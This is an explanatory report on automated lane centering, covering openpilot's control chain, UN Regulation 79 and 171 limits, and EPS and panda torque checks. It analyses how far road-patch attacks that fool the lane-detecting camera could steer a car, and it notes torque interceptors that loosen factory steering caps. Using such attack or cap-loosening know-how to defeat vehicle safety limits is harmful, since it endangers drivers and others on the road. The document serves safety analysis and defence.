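# Steering torque and lateral acceleration limits as a bound on attacks against lane keeping

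## How lane keeping steers a car and where the limits act

Lane keeping, which researchers often call automated lane centering (ALC), is automatic steering that holds a car in its lane while the driver stays responsible. Tesla, Toyota, Honda, Volvo and many other makers sell it. Most of these systems find the lane with a front camera. Someone who changes what the camera sees, for instance by laying a printed patch on the road, can make the car steer the wrong way. Such a misdirection attack requires no access to the car.

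Limits usually apply between the steering decision and the front wheels, restricting how hard and how fast the steering can act. They may cap the torque (the twisting force on the steering), the steering angle, the rate at which either one changes, or the resulting sideways motion. These limits do not rely on the camera, so false lane lines painted by an attacker do not loosen them, and the car can still move sideways only as fast as they allow.

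### From camera image to sideways motion

Most published attack studies use openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver assistance software, because anyone can read and run its code. The owner mounts a camera device on the windscreen and connects it to the car's own steering and cruise control. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a study of misleading road patches, traces a steering command through openpilot version 0.7.0, released in December 2019.

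Twenty times a second, a neural network receives an image 512 pixels wide and 256 high, along with 512 numbers carried over from the previous image. These numbers steady the result, since lane lines hardly change shape in a twentieth of a second. The network outputs three curves for the left lane line, the right lane line and a predicted driving path. Each curve consists of 192 points, one metre apart, with an uncertainty for every point and a confidence for the whole curve. The software fits a cubic polynomial to each curve and averages the three to get the desired path, giving more weight to the curves with higher confidence.

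A controller then works out how to follow that path using model predictive control (MPC), which simulates the next moments of driving and picks the steering that best fits the path within the car's physical constraints. It calculates a desired steering angle every 50 milliseconds from the desired path, the current speed and the current steering angle.

The last software step runs faster, at 100 times a second. It compares the desired steering angle with the present one and sends a change over the CAN bus, the car's internal data network. The system that Sato and colleagues describe limits this change to 0.25° in each 10-millisecond step, or 1.25° between one camera image and the next. If a single corrupted image makes the controller command 90°, the steering angle can change by only 1.25° before a new image arrives. Sato and colleagues estimate that at 45 mph (72 km/h) this moves the car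 sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. One bad image is therefore harmless, and an attack has to corrupt many images in a row for the steering angle to build up.

The command finally reaches the electric power steering (EPS), the motor and control unit that turn the front wheels, and the car starts to follow an arc. comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9* define "lateral delay" as the time a car needs to reach the sideways acceleration that openpilot has commanded, made up of computing time, motor delay and the slow response of the steering. This delay varies between models and even between two cars of the same model, but it is the same for wrong commands as for right ones.

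Current versions of openpilot have a shorter chain. According to the *openpilot 0.11* notes, comma.ai began shipping driving models in 2021 that make no reference to lane lines, and according to the *openpilot 0.10* notes, MPC was removed completely from steering. The network now outputs the curvature the car should follow. A patch that fooled the 2019 model might therefore have no effect on a recent one, or might need a different design. A request still has to pass from the software to the EPS, though, and the limits along that path matter as much as before.

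### Lateral acceleration and jerk

Lateral acceleration is a car's sideways acceleration, measured in metres per second squared (m/s²). On a curve, it equals the car's speed squared divided by the curve's radius. A car taking a bend of 200 m radius at 72 km/h (20 m/s) has a lateral acceleration of 20²/200 = 2 m/s². This is about a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity, and a bag on the passenger seat may start to slide.

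Lateral jerk is the rate at which lateral acceleration changes, in m/s³. If the driver eases into that same bend, taking two seconds to reach 2 m/s², the jerk is 1 m/s³ and the passengers barely notice. If the driver swerves to miss a pothole and reaches 2 m/s² in a fifth of a second, the jerk is 10 m/s³ and the passengers are thrown sideways. Criticality Metrics' *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)*, an entry in an online catalogue of measures of traffic danger, lists a bound of 0.5 g/s, or roughly 5 m/s³, which it attributes to UN Regulation No. 79, the international rules on steering equipment.

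At the start of an attack, when the car is still going straight, the jerk limit restricts how quickly lateral acceleration can build up. Once it has built up, the lateral acceleration limit restricts how quickly the car gains sideways speed.

### What a misdirection attack corrupts

The attack alters the camera image so that the detected lines bend, and the desired path bends with them. The controller then computes a steering angle that would be correct if the road really curved that way. When the car begins to turn, the camera turns too, and the next image shows a different piece of road. An attacker has to plan for this feedback, which is why Sato and colleagues simulate the car's motion while they design a patch.

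Several other signals stay accurate. Wheel sensors still measure the car's speed, a sensor on the steering column measures the steering angle, and another measures the torque from the driver's hands. The brake pedal and the cancel button still work. A limit based only on these signals gives the same result whether or not an attacker has painted the road.

Such a limit can even work out the sideways motion. Ignoring tyre slip, lateral acceleration is approximately

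a = v² × θ / (n × w),

where v is the speed, θ the steering wheel's angle in radians, n the steering ratio (how many degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels) and w the distance between the axles. A 2017 Toyota RAV4 has a steering ratio of about 16.9 and 2.65 m between its axles. Ten degrees at the steering wheel then give about 1.6 m/s² at 72 km/h and 3.5 m/s² at 108 km/h. comma.ai does a fuller version of this sum routinely: its dataset *comma steering control* carries a column of lateral acceleration computed from the steering angle and a model of the vehicle, with no camera involved.

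The limit blocks steering commands that are too large, but it passes any wrong command that is small enough, whichever sensors the limiter uses. Speed and steering angle show how sharply a car is turning but not whether the road turns too. A gentle, steady pull to the left produces the same readings on a left-hand bend as on a straight road with an attacker's patch on it.

The torque limit also depends on accurate signals. If the electric power steering (EPS) receives a false, very low speed, it will permit the high torque meant for parking, which on a motorway could steer the car off the road before anyone reacts. Falsifying that signal requires access to the car's data network, which an attacker cannot get by painting marks on the road.

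### Torque control and angle control

Torque control is one of two ways that cars accept steering commands. The software requests a twisting force, and the wheel settles where that force balances the force from the tyres pushing it back towards centre. In steady cornering, the torque needed rises roughly in line with lateral acceleration and is nearly independent of speed. A cap on torque therefore roughly caps lateral acceleration, though friction in the steering and the sideways slope of the road make the relation less exact.

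Under angle control, the software requests a steering angle, and the EPS supplies the torque needed to reach it, up to its own maximum. In the RAV4 example, raising the speed by half more than doubled the lateral acceleration produced by the same ten degrees of steering. A safe cap on the angle, or on its rate of change, therefore has to shrink as the car goes faster.

The choice between torque and angle requests also affects override, in which the driver regains control by turning the wheel against the system or cancelling it. When lane keeping requests a torque, the driver pushes against a force with a known maximum. When it requests an angle, the electric power steering (EPS) may treat the driver's push as an error and add torque to cancel it, unless its firmware is designed to yield.

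Sato and colleagues express their steering limit in degrees per step, but openpilot's code steers the 2017 RAV4, the car their data came from, by torque. Their 0.25° limit therefore simplifies how that car's steering would behave, and the real motion could be slower or faster.

### Where a limit can sit

A steering limit can act in the control software. openpilot scales its torque request to a standard range and then restricts how quickly the request may change, according to the notes to the *comma steering control* data. A limit is easiest to add here but also weakest, because the code runs on the same computer as the neural network and any user can edit it. comma.ai does not rely on it for safety, stating in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the network or anything else running on the windscreen device.

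openpilot uses a gateway called the panda, a small separate computer between the device running openpilot and the car. The panda's firmware inspects steering messages on their way to the car's data network and blocks those outside set limits. It also tracks whether openpilot may send control commands. Switching on cruise control grants permission, and pressing the brake pedal withdraws it immediately. The safety code is now in a public repository named opendbc, and comma.ai bans from its servers anyone whose modified version of openpilot changes that code without preserving the full set of safety tests.

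The steering command then reaches the EPS firmware, which the car's maker or its supplier writes. This firmware matters because the steering motor is stronger than the driver's arms. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* states that "Cars can overpower humans." Makers define special messages for driver assistance and cap the torque these messages can produce. openpilot steers through the same messages, so the caps apply to it too. A factory-fitted lane-keeping system has no panda, and the EPS is its last electronic check.

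Approval rules limit what the whole car may do, and the maker can't sell the car unless it complies. No component in the car enforces these rules by intercepting commands, so the maker has to choose software and EPS values that comply. UN Regulation No. 79 sets such rules for ACSF category B1, its term for driver-activated steering that helps keep a car in its lane.

The software, the gateway and the EPS apply their limits one after another, so the bound is whichever limit is strictest on a given car at a given moment. A simulation that includes only one of the three can overstate how far an attack would move the car.

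None of these limits can be as strict as one might like, because lane keeping has to follow real bends, and any steering that a bend requires is also available to an attacker. *Limitations*, a page of comma.ai's openpilot documentation, warns that the system may fail in sharp curves because its torque is limited by design. The same page lists worn markings, tar marks, shadows and road cracks among the things that can upset lane centering, so a car can be misdirected even without an attacker.

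### How much room a car has

The natural measure of damage is the distance to the lane line. A car in the exact centre of its lane has half the difference between the lane's width and its own width to spare on each side:

margin = (lane width − car width) / 2.

Sato and colleagues calculate that, in standard US lanes, a RAV4 can move 0.735 m sideways on a highway and 0.285 m on a local road before its mirror crosses the line. The local lane is 0.9 m narrower, which removes more than 60 per cent of the margin, although speeds there are usually lower. Both figures assume the car is perfectly centred. A car that already sits 20 cm to the left has 20 cm less room on that side.

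Time to lane departure is the time from the first wrong steering to the moment the car's side crosses the line. Sato and colleagues count an attack as successful when this time is shorter than 2.5 seconds, which they take as an average driver's reaction time. This is a sensible test of whether the car leaves the lane before the driver can react, but an attack that takes longer can still push the car out of the lane. The car is already moving sideways when the driver acts, and stopping that motion takes more room.

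If a car is drifting sideways at speed u and the driver steers back at lateral acceleration b, the car needs an extra u²/(2b) of room before the drift stops. For a drift of 0.5 m/s and a correction of 2 m/s², this is about 6 cm. At 1 m/s it is 25 cm, which is nearly the whole margin on a local road. The true distance is longer because the correction takes time to build up.

An attack is therefore *recoverable* here when a driver who responds after a stated reaction time can stop the sideways motion before the car leaves its lane. In symbols, with y for the distance already drifted when the driver responds:

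y + u²/(2b) < margin.

Steering limits restrict y and u. The driver determines the reaction time and, largely, b. Car engineers study much the same question for faults and call it controllability. For example, *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* describes closed-track trials in a modified Jeep Cherokee, at up to 110 km/h, that tested how well drivers can control a steering failure while the car is steering itself.

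comma.ai has made recoverability a design requirement. Its documentation page *Safety* lists two main demands on openpilot: that the driver can retake manual control immediately, by braking or pressing cancel, and that the car "must not alter its trajectory too quickly for the driver to safely react". A footnote translates the second into numbers. Under the lateral limits of two international standards that comma.ai follows, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, a car at maximum actuation needs 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. One metre is more than either margin, and 0.9 seconds is well short of 2.5. On those figures a car could obey its limits throughout and be out of its lane before an average driver had touched the wheel. Whether that happens on real roads depends on how tight the limits are in practice, how much of the permitted steering an attack can actually obtain, and how fast drivers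 respond when the wheel moves under their hands. The limits either leave the driver time to recover or merely delay the lane departure.

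## What regulations and standards require

UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, sets binding limits on how hard lane-keeping systems may steer. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes it under a 1958 agreement by which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, 48 parties were applying the regulation at the time of a 2023 vote. The lane-keeping category, B1 of the "automatically commanded steering functions" (ACSF), dates from 2017. Before then, the provisions for automated steering covered only speeds up to 10 km/h.

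UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) contains the B1 rules in its consolidated text of November 2018. UNECE has amended them several times since, and two versions, the 03 and 04 series, now apply in parallel. Supplements to both took effect on 26 September 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so a manufacturer applying for approval today has to read the 2018 figures together with the later changes.

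### Limits on sideways motion

For each range of speeds, the maker declares a maximum lateral acceleration. Below that value, and within the operating conditions that the maker also declares, the system must keep the car from crossing a lane marking. UNECE restricts what the maker may declare. For cars and light vans the values are:

| Speed | Lowest permitted maximum | Highest permitted maximum |
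|---|---|---|
| 10 to 60 km/h | 0 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| over 60 to 100 km/h | 0.5 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| over 100 to 130 km/h | 0.8 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| over 130 km/h | 0.3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |

For buses and heavier goods vehicles, the highest value is 2.5 m/s² at every speed. The lowest is zero up to 30 km/h, 0.3 m/s² from 30 to 60 km/h, and 0.5 m/s² above 60 km/h.

The 3 m/s² figure caps the lateral acceleration a maker may declare, so a given car may have a much lower limit. Under the 2018 text, a car may exceed its declared value by up to 0.3 m/s² but may not exceed 3 m/s². If a maker declares 1 m/s², lane keeping may produce at most 1.3 m/s², so an attacker who bends the lane lines gets less than half the lateral acceleration that the cap would allow.

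The lowest permitted values also matter because they stop a maker from preventing misdirection attacks by reducing the steering to almost nothing. At 120 km/h, a car needs a lateral acceleration of 0.8 m/s² to follow a bend of about 1,400 m radius, and 3 m/s² to follow one of 370 m. Any car approved for lane keeping at that speed must manage at least the gentler bend.

The jerk limit of 5 m/s³ applies to a moving average over half a second, which is simply the change in lateral acceleration divided by the time:

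[a(t) − a(t − 0.5 s)] / 0.5 s ≤ 5 m/s³.

Lateral acceleration may thus rise by at most 2.5 m/s² in any half-second, but the rule does not limit how quickly it rises within that time. A rise of 2.5 m/s² in a tenth of a second, a jerk of 25 m/s³, would comply if the acceleration then held steady. A car on a straight road would need 0.6 seconds to reach 3 m/s² if jerk were limited to 5 m/s³ at every instant, but could reach it in just over half a second under the averaged limit. The real difference is smaller because steering motors and tyres respond too slowly for an instantaneous jump.

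ISO 11270, a 2014 standard for lane-keeping assistance from the International Organization for Standardization, sets the same limits of 3 m/s² for lateral acceleration and 5 m/s³ for lateral jerk. comma.ai follows it for openpilot. An ISO standard binds a maker only where a law, a contract or the maker's own policy adopts it, whereas a car that exceeds the B1 limits cannot get approval under UN Regulation No. 79.

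Two related classes of steering have kinds of limit that B1 lane keeping lacks. When a car changes lane automatically at the driver's command (category C), the manoeuvre may add at most 1 m/s² to the lateral acceleration that the lane's curve requires. A lane-keeping system may use all the lateral acceleration its maker has declared, even on a straight road. A relative limit would also be hard to enforce against a misdirection attack, because the car has to know the lane's true curve and usually learns it from the camera. Emergency steering, which swerves to avoid a collision, may shift the car by at most 0.75 m on a side where the road has no lane marking. This limits distance, which determines whether the car leaves its lane. For B1 the regulation limits only acceleration and jerk, so the distance keeps growing for as long as the wrong steering lasts.

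### Override force and hands-off warnings

The driver must be able to override lane keeping with no more than 50 newtons of force at the steering wheel rim, about the weight of a 5 kg bag. Torque is force times radius, so the limit is 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 newton metres (Nm) on a wheel of 19 cm radius and 8.5 Nm on one of 17 cm. Most drivers can manage that with one hand. The driver must also be able to switch the system off with a single action, after which it stays off until the driver deliberately turns it on again.

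The force limit ensures that the driver can override the system by turning the wheel. It has no effect until the driver does so, and for that period the regulation relies on keeping the driver's hands on the wheel.

A B1 system must detect whether the driver is holding the wheel. If the driver is not, it must display a picture of hands on a steering wheel within 15 seconds. By 30 seconds, the hands or the wheel in the picture must turn red and a warning sound must start. If the driver still does not respond, the system must switch itself off within another 30 seconds and sound an emergency signal, different from the earlier warning, for at least five seconds or until the driver takes hold.

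A driver can therefore keep both hands off the wheel for 15 seconds before the car has to display a warning, and for a minute before it has to stop steering. By the 2.5-second measure that Sato and colleagues used, a patch attack is over long before the first visual warning. The warnings may still shorten reaction times by teaching drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

The car must also give a visual warning, together with a sound or a vibration, when the system reaches the limit of its operating conditions, the driver is not steering and a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking. This works in a bend that is too sharp for the system. It may fail in a misdirection attack, because software that has accepted false lane lines can place the car between them while a tyre crosses the real line.

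### What the approval tests measure

Before approval, a test body called a Technical Service drives the car on a track. UNECE specifies a flat, dry surface with good grip, a lane at least 3.5 m wide, and markings in good condition. The manufacturer relies largely on documents to show compliance for other types of marking and the rest of the speed range.

In the basic lane-keeping test, the driver lets go of the wheel and the car follows a curve that requires 80 to 90 per cent of its declared maximum lateral acceleration, or 2.4 to 2.7 m/s² for a car declared at 3 m/s². The car passes if it crosses no lane marking and stays within the jerk limit.

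The Technical Service then picks a speed and a radius that would require a lateral acceleration more than 0.3 m/s² above the declared maximum. The system should steer less sharply than the lane lines require, and the car passes if its lateral acceleration and jerk stay within the limits. Of all the B1 tests, this one is closest to a misdirection attack, because the limiter has to cap an excessive steering demand, as it would if the bend were a false one painted on the road. It doesn't reproduce the jerk of such an attack, however, because a test track usually bends gradually, while a false line can suddenly swing across the camera image. No B1 test includes such a sudden change.

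The override test uses low lateral acceleration. The car follows a curve that needs 80 to 90 per cent of the lowest value in the table, or 0.64 to 0.72 m/s² between 100 and 130 km/h, and the driver steers against the system until the car leaves the lane. In an attack, the system could be steering several times harder when the driver intervenes. The 50 N limit also applies in that case, but the manufacturer shows compliance with documents.

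In the hands-off test, the driver originally released the wheel and waited for the whole sequence of warnings, once at low speed and once at high speed. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments* lists a later change that ends the high-speed run at the first visual warning, on the grounds that the low-speed run already checks the rest. Other changes require testers to record at least 100 samples a second and apply a specified filter to the acceleration signal, and allow them to measure the override force with either the car's internal torque sensor or a steering robot.

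One test in the regulation checks whether a car wrongly reacts to a flat object on the road. The tester lays down a plastic sheet 0.8 m wide, 2 m long and less than 3 mm thick, in a colour that contrasts with the surface, and drives towards it. The car passes if it does not react. The set-up resembles a road-patch attack, but the test applies only to emergency steering around obstacles. UNECE prescribes no equivalent test for lane keeping.

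### Must the limits hold when the lane lines are wrong?

The wording of the B1 rules makes no exception for bad lane detection. The jerk limit, for instance, covers the jerk "generated by the system", whatever the cause. But the tests use real, well-kept markings. Annex 6, which covers the safety of electronic control systems, determines whether anyone has to check the limits with wrong lane lines.

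Annex 6 governs how the maker designs the system and what the maker must disclose, but it does not specify performance. The maker must explain the system's functions, list its inputs and outputs, and describe a "safety concept", the measures that keep the system safe with and without a fault. The maker must also analyse how the system behaves under any individual hazard or fault that affects vehicle control. The Technical Service checks that the design meets the regulation's performance requirements "under non-fault and fault conditions".

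A maker therefore has to argue that the acceleration and jerk limits still hold when a fault occurs. The annex does not prescribe a separate monitor for this purpose. It mentions falling back to partial operation, switching to a backup, or dropping the function altogether as possible responses to a fault, and leaves the choice to the maker. An independent limiter that works from speed and steering angle would be a natural way to make the case. A maker who relied on the lane-detecting software to limit itself would have a harder time making it.

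It is less clear whether a deceived camera counts as a fault, because its hardware is working and the image shows what is on the road. The annex also requires measures for environmental conditions, but its examples are climate, temperature, dust, water and ice. A strict assessor could still argue that a false lane line is a hazard with a bearing on vehicle control, so the maker must analyse it. The requirement that the system cause no safety-critical risks even without a fault supports this argument. The stricter reading seems better, because the general duty probably matters more than the gaps in the list of examples, but the text does not settle the question.

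The required tests cover less than the required analysis. The Technical Service must simulate a failure in at least one unit by feeding other parts of the system the signals that the failed unit would produce, and it must not combine failures in several units. It could choose the camera and feed in false lane lines, but it could also choose a wheel sensor instead, so a car can be approved without anyone having tested how it steers in response to false lane lines.

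### The dispute over the acceleration ceiling

The lateral acceleration limit can make a car run wide even when the system detects the lane lines correctly. This happens if a bend tightens partway round and following it would take more acceleration than the limit permits.

In September 2019 the working group received a revised proposal to change the B1 acceleration values. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2019), the proposal would also have let a car change speed during the test to stay within the maximum in curves. In February 2020 the United Kingdom proposed letting lane keeping exceed the maximum where the car could not otherwise hold its position in the lane, such as in a tightening curve (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*, 2020). Later documents superseded both proposals.

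The British argument is strong for ordinary driving, because a car that leaves its lane in a bend to comply with a controllability rule is not obviously safer than one that briefly steers harder. But the exception would undo much of the limit's value against a misdirection attack. The car would have to use its lane detection to determine that it could not hold its position, and a patch that imitates a tightening curve would produce that result and loosen the limit while the camera's reading of the lane was false.

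Slowing down avoids this problem. A car that drops from 108 to 90 km/h needs about 31 per cent less lateral acceleration to take the same bend. If the bend is false, the car brakes unnecessarily, which can be dangerous in dense traffic but does not make it move sideways any faster.

### Regulation No. 171 and combined systems

Many cars now combine lane keeping with automatic speed control, and some can start a lane change themselves. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, introduced a separate approval for these driver control assistance systems (DCAS), which provide sustained help with both steering and speed while the driver stays responsible. UNECE wrote it to allow systems that go beyond what the 03 series of No. 79 permits.

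The maker largely decides which regulation applies. No. 171 applies to any steering function that the maker declares to be part of a DCAS, whether or not the function is also approved under No. 79. Without that declaration, a function approved under No. 79 stays outside No. 171, even if the car controls its speed at the same time. Two cars that feel much the same to drive can therefore be approved under different rules.

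UN Regulation No. 171 addresses sideways motion through "controllability", which it defines as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided in a hazardous condition, whether the hazard comes from the driver, the system or outside. This is close to a measure of whether an attack is recoverable, and closer than an acceleration limit alone, but it is harder to verify. UNECE compensates with a broader assessment that combines an audit of the maker's safety documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of cars after sale.

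How strictly each requirement in the regulation applies depends on its wording. If a system "shall" do something, UNECE expects it to do so always, including in every relevant test. If it "shall aim to" do something, outside disturbances may excuse a different result. If it "shall be designed to" do something, assessors look mainly at the design. A manufacturer could argue that an attacker's patch is an outside disturbance, so a "shall aim to" requirement protects less against misdirection than a fixed numerical limit does.

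The greater change from No. 79 is in driver monitoring. A DCAS must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, eyes are on the road, or both. If not, it must give distinct warnings and eventually stop the car. UNECE concedes that such monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking ahead but thinking of something else. Still, a driver who is watching the road is more likely to notice a false swerve than one who merely rests a hand on the wheel.

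The 01 series of amendments to the regulation took effect on 26 September 2025, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a draft 02 series that covers system-initiated manoeuvres off the highway and during phases without hands-on requests, and sets stricter requirements for driver monitoring and controllability. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles sent the draft forward for a vote in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but had reservations about the rest, since the longer hands-off phases might bring these systems too close to automated driving. In a misdirection attack, these changes would make the driver more likely to be watching the road, but the driver's hands would have to move further to reach the wheel.

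### China and the United States

Neither China nor the United States belongs to the 1958 agreement, so neither requires approval under UN Regulation No. 79 or No. 171 for a vehicle to be sold there.

China's 2020 national standard for lane-keeping assistance in passenger cars, GB/T 39323, is recommended rather than compulsory, as the "T" indicates. In September 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft compulsory standard for combined driver assistance systems, the Chinese counterpart to the systems covered by UN Regulation No. 171.

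In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set no maximum torque, lateral acceleration or jerk for lane keeping. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate a steering system once it is on the road and order a recall if it finds a safety defect, but no official measures the steering limits before sale. The limits on an attack are therefore those the carmaker programmed into the steering unit, plus comma.ai's own limits if the car runs openpilot.

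## What steering units and openpilot's safety code enforce

### The manufacturer's torque limit

The motor in an EPS unit produces about one horsepower, but lane keeping can normally use only a small part of it. The EPS firmware caps driver-assistance torque, and the cap usually depends on the car's speed. Carmakers rarely publish these caps, so much of what outsiders know comes from people who have connected their own computers to cars.

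comma.ai's early safety document, *openpilot Safety*, describes two of these caps. On Hondas, the EPS holds the torque to so small an amount that no message can jerk the wheel. On Toyotas, the EPS does not respond to commands beyond 1,500 units in either direction, the unit being Toyota's own. Some makers also restrict how fast the wheel may turn. comma.ai's code for Subarus briefly cuts the torque if the wheel keeps turning faster than 25° a second, because the EPS may otherwise report a fault. The programmers added a comment that the figure is inexact and that Subaru's real rule probably concerns the total change in angle over a longer time.

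Tesla places a comparable limit on how fast Autopilot can steer. According to *APP w041 autopilotRateSaturated*, a page in Tessie's third-party catalogue of Tesla alerts, the car compares the steering rate with the maximum over the last 250 milliseconds. If Autopilot's request exceeds the limit, the car temporarily restricts Autopilot and notifies the driver. This can happen at high speed on sharply curving roads. A false bend might trigger the same alert, but the page doesn't give the maximum rate.

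comma.ai tested what a car does without a suitable cap by applying a Toyota Prius's high-torque parking mode outside its intended speed range, on a closed airstrip. The comma.ai engineer who described the test thought the car was going to flip. It stayed upright, but he concluded that at motorway speed this mode could take a car off the road, or overturn it, before even an attentive driver reacted. He published no measurements, so the test gives no figure for torque or lateral acceleration. It does show that the driver's ability to overpower the steering comes from the cap in the firmware and disappears when the firmware applies the wrong one.

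According to comma.ai, an outside safety computer could not fully replace that cap, because it would have to calculate the steering rate from the angle sensor on the car's data network. Carmakers did not design that sensor for safety-critical use, and it can glitch or fail. The EPS can calculate the rate more dependably from how it drives its own motor.

Some owners loosen the manufacturer's torque cap by editing the torque table in the EPS firmware. Others install a torque interceptor, a device wired to the sensor that measures the driver's effort. The interceptor reports effort that the driver isn't making, and the EPS amplifies it as if it were real. comma.ai considers a small change to the table much safer than an interceptor and does not use interceptors itself.

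*Torque Limits*, in the documentation for one such device, Torque Interceptor 2, lists the device's own three limits: an absolute maximum, a rate limit, and a limit that depends on the driver's torque. The maker argues that these need not vary with speed, because the same steering takes more torque when the car is going faster. Holding a given steering angle does take more torque at higher speed, but that angle also produces more lateral acceleration. The two effects roughly cancel, so a fixed torque cap does not limit lateral acceleration more strictly on a motorway. On a car with an interceptor, the bound on a misdirection attack depends on the limits chosen by whoever programmed the device.

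### How the driver regains control

A panda running comma.ai's safety firmware starts up silent. According to *opendbc*, the guide to the repository that holds the safety code, software must select a safety mode before it can send any messages to the car. The released firmware leaves out some modes, including the one that would allow every message. Within a mode, the variable controls_allowed records whether the software may steer, and the driver can withdraw that permission by braking.

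*openpilot Safety* describes a second safeguard on Toyotas. Braking also switches off the car's own cruise control, and the panda blocks control messages whenever cruise control is inactive. A driver who brakes during an attack therefore stops the false steering even if openpilot's main software has frozen.

According to the early document, the driver can retake control by pressing either the brake or the accelerator. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes this as the standard behaviour but mentions a setting that lets the driver accelerate with openpilot engaged, as Tesla and General Motors allow. The current *Safety* page lists only the brake pedal and the cancel button as ways to retake control. A driver who tries to accelerate out of a swerve may therefore leave the steering active.

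On many torque-steered cars, turning the wheel against openpilot reduces its torque without withdrawing its permission to steer, and it resumes steering when the driver lets go. comma.ai's description of its steering dataset, *commaSteeringControl* (2023), notes that openpilot may take a moment to regain full control after the driver releases the wheel. If false lane lines are still in view by then, the car will steer the wrong way again. Turning the wheel is probably the quickest correction, but it doesn't end the automatic steering as braking does.

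comma.ai's reason for blocking messages so readily is that, in a system with a responsible driver, "doing nothing is always a safe option", as *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* puts it. This holds on a straight road. In the middle of a bend, a car that loses its steering torque tends to run wide, and the driver has to supply the missing torque at once. The principle therefore depends on the driver paying attention, which comma.ai lists as the first requirement of its safety model.

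### The torque check, step by step

comma.ai added its own limits in the panda after injecting test commands into cars. For a car steered by torque, the panda applies these tests to every steering message:

1. *Permission.* If controls_allowed is off, the message may request only zero torque.
2. *Maximum.* The request must not exceed the car's maximum in either direction.
3. *Change per message.* The request may rise by only a few units above the previous one. It may fall towards zero at any rate.
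4. *Gap to the measured torque.* On Toyotas and some other cars, the EPS reports the torque that its motor is producing, and the request may exceed this by only a set amount. If the gap becomes too large, the request has to come down.
5. *Driver resistance.* On many other cars, the panda reads the driver's torque instead and lowers the maximum when the driver pushes the other way.
6. *Change over a longer window.* The request may rise by only a set amount in a quarter of a second, however many messages arrive in that time.

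The reduction for driver resistance follows a simple formula:

permitted torque = M − k × (d − d₀),

where M is the normal maximum, d the driver's opposing torque, d₀ the resistance the driver can apply before anything changes, and k a multiplier. The result can't exceed M or fall below zero. With made-up values of M = 300, d₀ = 50 and k = 2, a driver who resists with 100 units reduces the permitted torque to 200. At 200 units of resistance the system may not steer against the driver at all. The driver does not have to match the motor's full torque to stop it.

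If a message fails any test, the panda discards it rather than reducing the torque to a permitted value, and resets its record of the last requested torque to zero. A program that suddenly requests full torque therefore gets none, and has to start again with a request close to zero.

A misdirection attack would seldom cause such a violation, because openpilot's own software applies matching limits before it sends a message. A false bend therefore produces requests that rise at the permitted rate, and the panda passes them. The check protects against faulty software that would send larger requests. If an attacker deceives the camera, it only keeps the steering from building up faster than the maximum rate permitted on a real bend.

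comma.ai tests this code more strictly than the rest of openpilot. *opendbc* lists unit tests for every supported car variant, which between them must run every line of the safety logic. An automatic checker also compares the code with MISRA C:2012, a set of programming rules that the car industry developed, and comma.ai plants deliberate errors to confirm that the checker finds them. *Safety* mentions further tests on hardware and in cars before each release. All this makes it likely that the panda applies the chosen limits correctly. Whether those limits are tight enough is a separate matter, which line coverage cannot settle.

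### From zero to full torque on a Toyota

*openpilot Safety* states that on Toyotas the torque request must take at least 1.5 seconds to rise from zero to its maximum. comma.ai has since reduced this to 1.0 second for cars that use its newer steering controller, which *commaSteeringControl* says arrived with openpilot 0.8.15. The maximum is still 1,500 units.

openpilot sends a Toyota 100 steering messages a second. Under the old limit each could add 10 units, so full torque took 150 messages. Under the new one each can add 15 and full torque takes 100:

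| Time after the first message | Old limit: 10 units per message | New limit: 15 units per message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 100 | 150 |
| 0.25 s | 250 | 375 |
| 0.5 s | 500 | 750 |
| 1.0 s | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 1.5 s | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Throughout the first second, an attack can therefore get 1.5 times as much torque as before. If lateral acceleration is proportional to torque, the car also moves 1.5 times as far sideways in that second. In exchange, comma.ai gained quicker response on real bends.

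The request may exceed the measured motor torque by at most 350 units. If the motor did not respond at all, the request would stop at 350 after about a quarter of a second. The limit rarely restricts the request when the motor responds normally. openpilot's default steering delay for torque-steered Toyotas is 0.12 seconds, during which the request rises by 180 units, about half the permitted gap. The limit matters more when something prevents the motor from following, because it keeps a large request from building up and taking effect all at once when the obstruction clears.

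The quarter-second window guards against messages that arrive too often. At the normal rate, 25 messages in that time can add 375 units, and comma.ai's 2025 code permitted 450, a margin of 20 per cent. Without the window, faulty software that sent a thousand messages a second could reach full torque in a tenth of a second, even if each message satisfied the 15-unit rule. The window increases that time to at least half a second.

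When reducing torque, openpilot's software removes at most 25 units per message, so going from full torque to none takes 0.6 seconds. According to a comment in the code, the older RAV4 reports a steering fault if the torque falls by 45 units or more. The panda does not enforce the 25-unit limit, and it cuts off steering messages immediately when the driver brakes.

### Why equal torque gives unequal lateral acceleration

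In a steady turn, the road pushes the front tyres sideways. This force acts slightly behind the axis about which each wheel steers, so it tries to straighten the wheels, and the steering has to hold them against it. For a car with no help from the driver, a simple balance gives

a = n × (T − f) / (q × m × t),

where a is lateral acceleration, n the steering ratio, T the torque at the steering column, f the friction, q the share of the car's weight on the front wheels, m the mass and t the distance between the tyre force and the steering axis. The same torque turns a light car more sharply than a heavy one.

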